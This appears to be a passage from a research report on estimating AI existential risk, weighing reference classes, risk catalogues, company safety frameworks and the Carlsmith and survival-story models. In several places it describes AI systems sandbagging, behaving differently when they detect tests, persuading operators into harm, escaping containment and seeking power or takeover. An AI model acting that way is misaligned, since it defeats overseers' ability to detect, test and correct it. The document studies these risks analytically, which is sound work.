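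The reference class problem arises because an event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class one chooses. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for accounts that define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other accounts have their own versions of it, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. So a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling an estimate a personal judgment.

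Insurers and others who predict many cases at once are in a better position than people predicting whether AI will cause human extinction, which is an individual case. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case.

Two forecasters could both use Laplace's rule to estimate the risk of human extinction and disagree by a factor of nearly 300. Suppose one counts centuries. Humans have survived about 2,000 of them, so the chance of extinction in the next is 1/2,002, or about 0.05%. The other counts technologies that scientists once feared might end humanity and finds five, none of which has, so the chance that the next such technology will is 1/7, or about 14%.

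Both counts are correct. The class of centuries is large, but almost none of those centuries had advanced technology. Feared technologies are more similar to AI, but the class has so few cases that the 14% mostly reflects Laplace's initial 50%. If the initial probability is instead 1/100, with one virtual success, the same five cases give 1/105, or about 1%.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

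Forecasters often call an estimate based on similar cases an "outside view" and one based on a detailed model of the case itself an "inside view". *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2013) describes a disagreement between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about which to use when no past case is very similar.

Hanson thinks it is far too easy to invent new mechanisms and theories, so in unfamiliar cases, where nobody can test them, he says people should rely on concepts that have proved useful in familiar ones. Yudkowsky replies that a reference class works for problems with similar causes, such as how long it takes to write a textbook, but fails when the causes change, and that people then argue endlessly about which cases are similar. He recommends a "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes and drawing only loose conclusions,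 and only where the arguments strongly favour one side.

Yudkowsky also objects that reference classes can give more precise answers than anyone's knowledge supports. One example is a forecast that, in the next major phase of growth, the economy will take between a month and a year to double. Hanson replies that there need not be one true analogy, and he prefers categories that a substantial community of researchers has found useful.

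Hanson warns forecasters against giving too much probability to pathways they invent, while Yudkowsky warns against assuming that no new kind of pathway has opened. The same forecast can contain both errors, so neither warning settles which method to use for AI.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people should stop using the phrase "outside view." Kokotajlo explains that it originally meant forecasting from the statistics of a reference class of similar cases. People now also use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, or dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. People call one well-known model of AI timelines both an outside view and an inside view.

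The confusion matters because reference classes have earned a good reputation that the other methods may not deserve. Unlike a feeling that AI catastrophe sounds far-fetched, a record of past disasters includes events that surprised people. Kokotajlo suggests naming the method actually used and reserving "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or weaker similarities. By that standard, comparing AI with the arrival of humans among large animals is closer to an analogy than to a reference class.

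### Political forecasts over 25 years

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared experts' forecasts with base rates over an unusually long period. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of secessions and border changes. The last results came in during 2022.

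The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The base-rate forecast gives every country the same probability, equal to how often the event actually occurred over that horizon. This baseline is hard to beat because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

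| Subject and horizon | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts on nuclear weapons clearly beat the base rate at 10 and 25 years because they could tell which countries were likely to become nuclear powers. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the others. On borders, experts and non-experts both beat the base rate, but the experts did no better than the non-experts, and errors grew with the horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. Knowledge of particular cases can therefore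 improve on a base rate even 25 years ahead, though not equally in every subject.

At 25 years, the forecasts were on average 6 percentage points too high for nuclear weapons and 3 points too low for borders, so they do not show a general tendency to underestimate change. This is only indirect evidence about lists of pathways, since nobody asked the forecasters to make one.

Tetlock and colleagues also found a reason for low long-range estimates other than missing pathways. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters whose five-year estimate was 10% or more gave longer-range estimates lower than this formula implies. An undercount that grows with the horizon may therefore come partly from errors in adding up risk over time.

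The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers deliberately chose topics that change slowly. The base rates also depended on which countries they asked about. Five of the 42 questions about nuclear weapons ended in a declaration within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. If they had asked about 200 countries each time, including Iceland and Fiji, the same five events would have given a base rate of about 1%.

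When forecasts concern rare catastrophes, one event could reverse which group scores better. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, compared with 13% from the non-experts. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts if such an attack had occurred.

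### Combining the estimates

Muehlhauser recommends using several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and adjusting the result for what you know about the particular case. For example, someone choosing a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and how much they like Asian food. If they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet, they should ignore the combined result for an hour or so, because those sources don't reflect its effect.

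The weights can also change with the evidence. Davidson gives an example that starts with equal weights on three first-year chances of AGI (1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000). By 2020, the weight on 1/10 has fallen to 7%, because AGI would very likely have been built already if that chance were right. The combined estimate for AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

The method of averaging the two estimates of extinction risk, 0.05% and 14%, matters as much as the weights. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 7.2%, while the geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 0.8%. A better approach is to give more weight to the class that shares more causes with AI. That is the class of feared technologies, but five cases are still too few for a reliable estimate.

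Adjusting for inside knowledge is harder than it looks in hindsight. Muehlhauser cites the stall in processor speeds as a case suited to a well-informed inside view. A reader suspected that this judgment relied on hindsight. In response, a researcher who had been checking the chip industry's roadmaps for Muehlhauser reported finding warnings but no prediction of a stall.

Averaging makes sense only for estimates of the same thing. The historical rate of catastrophes that killed a tenth of humanity implies a 14% chance of another by 2100, and the five AI pathways in the earlier example have a combined probability of 9.6%. Averaging the two gives 12%, which is less than the historical figure alone, but adding a new danger cannot lower the total. If the AI pathways are independent of the older dangers and have no counterpart in the historical record, the total is 1 − 0.86 × 0.904, or 22%. For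 a war that AI makes more likely, the forecaster should add only the increase, since the historical rate already includes wars. Neither figure covers unlisted AI pathways without historical counterparts, so the forecaster still needs a catch-all for them.

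## What catalogues of AI risks include and omit

The right size for a catch-all category depends on how much the rest of the list leaves out. Forecasters can compare dozens of published lists of AI risks to find risks that some include and others omit, but this can't reveal risks that all of them omit.

### Merging 74 frameworks

The largest catalogue is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database first published in August 2024. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) searched for papers and reports that classify AI risks in general, followed citations and asked experts for suggestions. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks, ranging from headings such as "Privacy risks" to specific cases. The team sorted the entries using an existing classification, which they changed where entries didn't fit. The resulting classification has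 24 subdomains, which experts rated in the MIT Delphi study.

The average framework covers 8 of the 24, and the most thorough covers 20. Only 7% of frameworks include multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, and only two of the 74 documents include the welfare of AI systems. Some of these gaps are deliberate, since an author writing about mass casualties has good reason to leave out offensive content. But a total estimated from a single framework will probably leave out risks that have already been described elsewhere.

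Later versions of the MIT AI Risk Repository added many entries but hardly any new categories. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the database grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025, as the team added 31 frameworks to the original 43. The number of subdomains rose only from 23 to 24, with the addition of multi-agent risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that many of the new entries overlap, so it is unclear how many describe a new mechanism.

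The 74 frameworks are also far from independent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, added in December 2025, covers six risks chosen because the literature often discusses them. Adding it lengthens the Repository but reveals almost nothing about what the literature has missed. The same dependence makes a capture–recapture estimate unreliable. Two other additions are more informative because they start from events. One classifies 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI, and the other classifies 135 incidents involving chatbots. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the failures that drew the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

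Engineers have methods for finding hazards that no existing list includes. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a process step by step, applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity. For a cooling system, the team would ask what could cause no flow or too much flow, and what would happen next. The method works because the system has boundaries and an intended way of operating, which a general-purpose AI system lacks. Ziosi and colleagues think the complexity of general-purpose AI strains such techniques. They also cite a warning that taxonomies of AI risk may give a misleading sense of completeness where there are no data to check them against.

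### Pathways drawn as diagrams

A fault tree shows its gaps more openly than a catalogue does, because the analyst has to draw a box for whatever is missing. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a single type of disaster, in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains the power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

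- Self-improvement to superintelligence is possible.
- Someone builds a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Below these conditions, the tree has at least six catch-all boxes, including "other seed AI" and "other failure". One covers ways of making AI safe other than the two main approaches then under discussion.

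The tree names only one route to artificial general intelligence, a network of AIs such as an internet that "wakes up", and puts all others under "other AGI". A general system developed from today's language models would belong in that catch-all category. A system that was weaker overall but excelled at coding and AI research would fit a named category, the "self-improvement specialist". The tree covers both, but a forecaster who had given "other AGI" a 1% probability in 2016 would have badly underestimated what became the leading approach.

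Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, so their tree cannot give too low a total. A forecaster who wanted to add them would have to decide whether some gates are AND or OR. Barrett and Baum did not know, and labelled these gates "AND/OR?". One such gate joins the failures of four kinds of safety measure built into the seed AI. Suppose each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing. The chance that safety fails is 6% if all four measures must fail (AND) and 94% if one failure is enough (OR). Adding a fifth measure with the same chance of failing changes these figures to 3% and 97%, so the choice of gate matters far more than leaving out a measure.

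*Dimensional Characterization* is more limited still, with only one diagrammed scenario from hazard to harm for each of its six risks, which include biological weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Its limitations section describes the pathways as incomplete and says that other plausible scenarios may exist. The diagram for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. A forecaster who estimated the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack from the steps in the biological weapons diagram would get the probability of one scenario, in which a malicious actor uses one kind of design tool, and could easily mistake it for the probability of all such attacks.

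Nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough, according to Jackson and colleagues. Coverage remains partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have standard catalogues of attackers' methods.

### How much researchers gave to "other scenarios"

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

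- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they later fail catastrophically.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- AI leads to a war, or makes one much worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

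The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, compared with 20% for "other scenarios". Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

This counts against premise 3, that people do not make up for omissions by giving the catch-all more probability. The students with the pruned car diagram gave "all other" less than any equal division would have, whereas these researchers gave it the highest median of any answer. An equal split among six answers would have given each 17%, so a bias towards equal shares could explain much of that median, but the median does not suggest that the researchers neglected the catch-all.

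However, the 20% may include little allowance for unknown pathways. A respondent who knew of two unpublished scenarios and gave each 10% would have reached 20% without allowing anything for pathways that nobody had imagined. The survey's "other" category combined scenarios missing from the questionnaire with scenarios nobody had thought of, and only the second kind is a problem for a forecaster who has already included every scenario they know of.

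There is no record of AI catastrophes against which to check whether the survey's 20% was enough. If a forecaster adds up the named scenarios, gets 8%, and treats that as 80% of the total risk, the total is 10%. For the early Space Shuttle, the total risk was about five times the calculated risk. The same factor here would put the total at 40%, and the named scenarios would cover only a fifth of it. This comparison shows that a catch-all can be the largest item on the list and still be far too small, but it is loose because the Shuttle's factor also corrected for known failures that engineers had underrated.

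The respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%. They can fall short of 100% because each median may come from a different person. The 20% median for "other" is therefore not strictly the group's share, and rescaling the medians to add up to 100% would raise it to between 24% and 29%.

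The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar allowance in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. His estimates for individual sources include 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for "unforeseen" human-made risks and 1 in 50 for "other" human-made risks. Separating the last two avoids the ambiguity in the survey, because a risk that Ord had heard of but did not list individually falls under "other".

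The unforeseen entry is a fifth of Ord's total. This matches the survey's 20%, but the match means little because Ord's entry covers surprises from every human activity. AI is a single line without a breakdown, so readers can't tell how much of the 1 in 10 comes from AI pathways that nobody has described. Ord also warns that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The unforeseen entry could therefore range from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, and the upper end equals the estimate for AI.

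### Pathways that lists added late

According to the researchers who ran the 2020 survey, almost all its scenarios, except the one about a single hostile AI, had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. A forecaster who relied on well-known scenarios in 2016 might therefore have missed most of those in the questionnaire. This supports premise 1, that lists are incomplete. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, that lists cover less at longer horizons, because the main change in those four years was in which scenarios researchers had thought about. People could already have started a war or misused AI in 2016.

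Other late additions combine harms that were already on lists. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gradual collapse results from six familiar kinds of social risk, including biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy, much as many small emissions together change the climate. As the paper points out, Ord defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which excludes a series of events that are terrible only in combination. On a strict reading, that definition would exclude a slow accumulation of harms from Ord's whole table, including the "unforeseen" entry, because every entry must fit the definition.

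Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers harms that make one another worse. The argument is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to weapons and lower wages. Together these will do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow, so the catastrophe doesn't depend on an AI takeover.

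A small example occurred in the stock market on 6 May 2010, when one large sell order set off a chain of sales by high-frequency trading algorithms. Within half an hour, American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and then rebounded, according to *Dimensional Characterization*. Someone who checked each algorithm separately could have found nothing wrong, because the fall came from how the algorithms reacted to one another.

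Lists of separate items miss such cases because combinations far outnumber the items. The Repository's 24 subdomains form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. Suppose all 24 harms occur and none can cause a catastrophe alone, but each pair has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 − 0.999²⁷⁶, or 24%. A forecaster who judged the 24 harms one at a time would put that chance at zero. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the Repository does not capture interactions between risks.

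The 0.1% figure is invented, and real interactions could be much rarer. Some could even cancel out, as when distrust of online information makes disinformation less effective. Bales deliberately focuses on how things might go wrong and omits most of the ways they might go right, such as AI that helps defenders more than attackers. The argument is meant to show that the scenario deserves study and does not supply a probability to add to a list.

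### What companies promise to look for

Developers of advanced AI systems publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they will respond if a test finds one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Most of the companies monitor two to four risk areas, typically cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation or loss of control.

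One criterion was whether a company commits to a process for finding risks that nobody has identified. All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10%, where 10% means the framework barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and the Abu Dhabi company G42 suggest that their testers might come across new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a procedure for finding such risks.

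Companies also rarely explain why they leave out risks they know about. Cohere does explain, and it leaves out autonomy and self-replication partly because research on how likely they are is immature. That may be a sensible way to decide what to test this year, but leaving a pathway out of a probability estimate gives it a probability of zero, which immature research doesn't justify.

The scores measure written promises, and companies may do more or less than they promise. Anthropic described open-ended testing in a 2022 paper, but the reviewers examined only the frameworks. xAI promised to publish evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. The scores also predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, though G42 scored no better than the others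 on this criterion.

A law can make it safer for companies to leave unknown risks out of their frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company that promises to search for unknown risks therefore takes on a duty it might fail to meet, which it could avoid by promising only to test for cyberattacks.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four risks that signatories must always assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks from their models, starting from broad kinds of harm, such as harm to public health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In effect, the Code adds a rough partition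 of possible harms to its list and requires developers to search each part. It is hard to predict how thorough the search will be, because the Code specifies "state of the art" risk modelling and Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that would be.

Developers can also make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues say that safety cases are not meant to cover every possible risk. How well a safety case covers unlisted pathways depends on the kind of argument it makes. Stelling and colleagues distinguish arguments that a model lacks dangerous capabilities from arguments that controls would prevent harm even if it had them. The first kind needs a list of dangerous capabilities, while the second can cover some dangers that nobody has named. For example, a model that cannot reach the internet cannot do anything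 harmful there. But blocking internet access would not protect against a model that persuades its operators to do something harmful.

### OpenAI's framework since 2023

OpenAI's initial *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from late 2023, listed "Seeking out unknown-unknowns" as the second of its five key elements.

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* narrowed the list to three tracked areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Two of these conditions make unlisted pathways harder to add. Nobody can measure a danger that nobody has thought of, and a harm that builds up over decades is not immediate and may look reversible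 for most of that time.

The same revision created "research categories" for dangers that OpenAI could not yet assess well, including autonomous replication and "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents them as a way to keep pace with emerging capabilities. The categories let OpenAI list a new risk before anyone can measure it, which improves on a fixed list, but someone still has to think of the risk first.

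A developer can also remove a risk from its list while the risk remains. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped specifically testing how persuasive its models are, although recent ones had already reached its "medium" risk level. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its regulatory obligations, covers harmful manipulation. A forecaster who listed the risks OpenAI has published would get a different list depending on which document they used.

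### What open-ended testing can reveal

Open-ended testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave without following a fixed list of dangers, can reveal unlisted pathways while the stakes are still low. If testers catch a weak model hiding its abilities, for instance, forecasters can add that behaviour to their lists years before a model is capable enough for it to cause a disaster.

A search that finds nothing is much less informative. If 3,000 independent sessions turn up no new kind of failure, testers can be 95% confident that such failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions. A model with a million sessions a day could still produce almost a thousand such failures in that time. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, a concern raised at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe. Running more sessions does not solve that problem, because the model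 can behave well in all of them.

Even a clear result covers only what a model can do, which is one part of a pathway. Whether a model that can write malicious software causes a catastrophe depends on who uses it, what they attack and how well the target is defended. Attackers and defenders keep adapting, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that one representative chain of attack can cover the risks of even a single year, let alone several.

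For longer horizons, the most useful measure may be how often new kinds of failure appear from one model to the next. Developers could test each new model for the same number of sessions and count the kinds of failure that no earlier model had shown. In the growing-gap model described earlier, this count would roughly estimate λ, the rate at which new pathways open. A count that kept falling as models became more capable would be evidence against premise 2, and a rising count would support it. The count would cover only failures that appear within a session. It would miss harms that accumulate or combine across a whole society, because tests of a single model don't include elections or labour markets.

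## Whether omitted pathways lead to harm or to safety

Premise 5 is about the balance between overlooked dangers and overlooked safeguards, but counting new kinds of AI failure can only lengthen the list of dangers. Some forecasters have listed the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe, and others have listed the ways humanity could avoid one.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. He estimated the probability of each step in a chain, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

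| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
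| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures for the steps gives about 5%. Raising each of the first five figures by 15% (from 40% to 46%, for example) is enough to double the product. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith calls the product of his six conditions' probabilities a lower bound, since AI could seize power without meeting all six. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases, which would then make up between 16% and 28% of the new total.

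The estimate also leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as one caused by a terrorist with an obedient AI. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warns that a narrow definition can make a risk look smaller by moving part of it into another category. Carlsmith asks whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests asking instead whether humanity will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, because a world that gets to 2070 unharmed may still be in danger.

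But Carlsmith also doubted his scenario because it felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. Some of those unconsidered developments would be safeguards, which would lower the risk.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, and calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes his explanation of what goes wrong:

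- People update too little on the earlier stages. A world in which those stages have happened may be very different from today's.
- People overlook substitutes. If there is more than one way to reach a stage, some of the listed events may be unnecessary.
- People prefer middling probabilities. Ten stages at 80% each multiply to 11%, even if the right figure for each was 98%.

In 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver multiplied the chances of surviving six stages, each roughly 50%. But a candidate who had survived three of them would have been a strong favourite to survive the rest. If the chance at each of the last three stages had been 90%, the total would have been 9%.

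Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, replies that multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid, however many stages there are. Errors come from treating optional stages as required, or from using probabilities that do not take the earlier stages into account. So to show that a particular estimate is too low, a critic has to find a wrong probability or a missing pathway.

A missing route matters most when it bypasses a step that the forecaster considers unlikely. If people had a 25% chance of building the dangerous systems Carlsmith describes even without strong incentives, the probability of the second step would rise from 80% to 85%, and the total only from 5.1% to 5.5%. If there were instead a 25% chance of getting past the third step even when safe systems are not much harder to build, the probability of that step would rise from 40% to 55%, and the total to 7.1%.

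In response to the objection, Carlsmith repeated his calculation with three steps. He gave a 65% chance that the systems would become possible, 35% that safe ones would be much harder to build, and 20% that unsafe ones would cause a catastrophe, which again multiplies to about 5%. This suggests that the number of steps did not cause his low estimate, though he admits that he was used to thinking in six.

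In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares gave the same three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thinks even this is a little low, partly because a catastrophe could happen without all three steps. But those other routes explain almost none of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, because both figures come from multiplying the probabilities of the same steps. More than half of the gap, measured in ratios, comes from the last step, where Soares's figure is nearly five times Carlsmith's.

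Unlisted pathways may still matter within that step, because an AI might take over in many ways. Carlsmith finds takeover stories harder to tell without advanced nanotechnology or biotechnology, but adds that "things we can't think of right now" may be the largest source of danger by far. Soares, the more pessimistic of the two, thinks the known methods and unknown ways to exploit physics are together easily sufficient for takeover. He also says that most of his hope for the future rests on some surprise he has not thought of.

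### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They ask how humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years, and describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
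- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy it.

As before, the forecaster multiplies together each story's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones failed. If that chance is 50% for each of four stories, the chance of destruction is 6.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues work through estimates for several imaginary forecasters, including an "alignment fan" and a "cultural plateau fan" who each favour one survival story. They mention that one could add an option for "other survival stories", but leave that calculation to the reader. The table includes this option, assuming a 10% or 30% chance that something else saves humanity if the four named stories fail.

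| Forecaster | Chance of success for each story | Chance of destruction | With "other" at 10% | With "other" at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.007% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| Alignment fan | 10% to 50% | 22% | 19% | 15% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% to 30% | 48% | 43% | 34% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 66% | 59% | 46% |

The catch-all cuts every estimate by the same proportion, so it lowers the pessimist's figure by 20 percentage points and the moderate optimist's by less than two. But a pessimist would probably give the catch-all less than 30%. Someone who gives each named story a 10% chance has little reason to give the unnamed ones a higher chance, especially if four attempts at survival have already failed.

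Adding other survival stories also weakens one of the paper's main arguments. Cappelen and colleagues point out that someone who puts the chance of a plateau at 80% must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance to keep the risk under 5%. They think few people could justify so much confidence. If the other survival stories together have a 30% chance, alignment and oversight need only 64%.

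### The same product read in two ways

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe can be the same calculation as multiplying the probabilities that each path to survival fails. Harms discusses an example by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who lists five ways humanity could survive: nobody ever builds the dangerous AI (10%), ordinary training makes it safe (70%), better methods make it safe (70%), people shut it down after a near miss (60%), or it proves unable to defeat humanity (20%). The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

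The 2.6% estimate is too high if the blogger overlooked a sixth way to escape, but too low if humanity could suffer a disaster even though one of the five succeeds. Harms gives several examples of the second case, including the misuse of an AI that obeys its owner, which the blogger separately puts at 8%. If the two risks are independent, their combined probability is about 10%.

Destruction stories give a lower bound only if the listed steps are enough to cause a catastrophe, and survival stories give an upper bound only if a catastrophe requires every listed safeguard to fail. The blogger's list meets neither condition. Dung's proposal to combine the two bounds therefore works only if each list meets its condition.

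It also requires accurate figures. Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% is meant as a lower bound and covers only one kind of catastrophe by 2070. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is meant as an upper bound and covers thousands of years. These estimates cannot both be right, so at least one forecaster's probabilities are wrong, which is clear even without looking for missing pathways.

Dung's main example of an overlooked survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, where the safe ones restrain the dangerous ones. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree to add it as a fifth story. They also accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend could stay away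 for an unlisted reason, but that would be odd.

The comparison assumes that forecasters understand AI outcomes as well as people understand why guests miss parties. People have seen guests miss parties many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive or fail to survive superhuman AI. Forecasters are closer to the position of reactor analysts before the first core melt, when the list of known accident pathways was incomplete.

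The fifth story also shows how hard it can be to tell whether an omission makes a forecast too optimistic or too pessimistic. Cappelen and colleagues note that a mixed population of safe and dangerous AIs might bargain and leave humanity a share of the world's resources. But the AIs might fight instead, destruction might be easier for the dangerous ones than defence for the safe ones, and safety measures might make the safe ones weaker. A forecaster who had overlooked worlds with many AIs would have missed the possible bargain as well as these dangers.

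### Safeguards that fail together

Survival stories can all fail for the same reason, such as AI being much harder to control than expected. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the views of the pessimist, who thinks each story has a 90% chance of failing, and the strong optimist, who thinks it has a 10% chance. Each story then has a 50% chance of failing on its own. But the chance that all four fail is the average of 65.6% and 0.01%, or 33%, which is about five times the moderate optimist's figure.

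This is because each failure is evidence for the pessimist's view. If the first survival story fails, the second has an 82% chance of failing. The chance rises to about 89% for the third and 90% for the fourth if all the earlier ones have failed. A forecaster who gives each of the four a 50% chance makes the first error on Yudkowsky's list, in this case about survival stories. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also argues that someone with no reason to favour success or failure should put the chance of doom higher than it first appears, because of how the layers of protection relate to one another.

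When a list contains things that must all go right, omitting other pathways to safety makes the risk look too high. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) gives such a list, including that a leading developer has enough time, that researchers notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and that the organisation can tell real solutions from fake ones. Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

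If ten requirements were independent and each had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 0.1%. Soares recognises that they are not independent, and calls ignoring this the "dual fallacy". If there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes competent enough to meet all ten, the chance of survival is at least 10%, however many more requirements he adds. He remains pessimistic because he thinks such competence is unlikely, citing the American government's response to COVID-19, so his case depends much more on that judgment than on the length of his list.

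#### Survival stories that do not save anyone

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) objects that the four-story model treats each success as final. If many weak AI systems gradually make society fragile, humanity could reach a technical plateau, where scientific barriers prevent stronger AI, and still collapse later.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that they would not call this a technical plateau, since the AI was powerful enough to destroy humanity over a long period. This definition keeps the formula correct but changes what the forecaster has to estimate. A forecaster who gives a technical plateau a 50% chance because AI progress may stall has to lower that figure to allow for the damage that stalled AI could still do.

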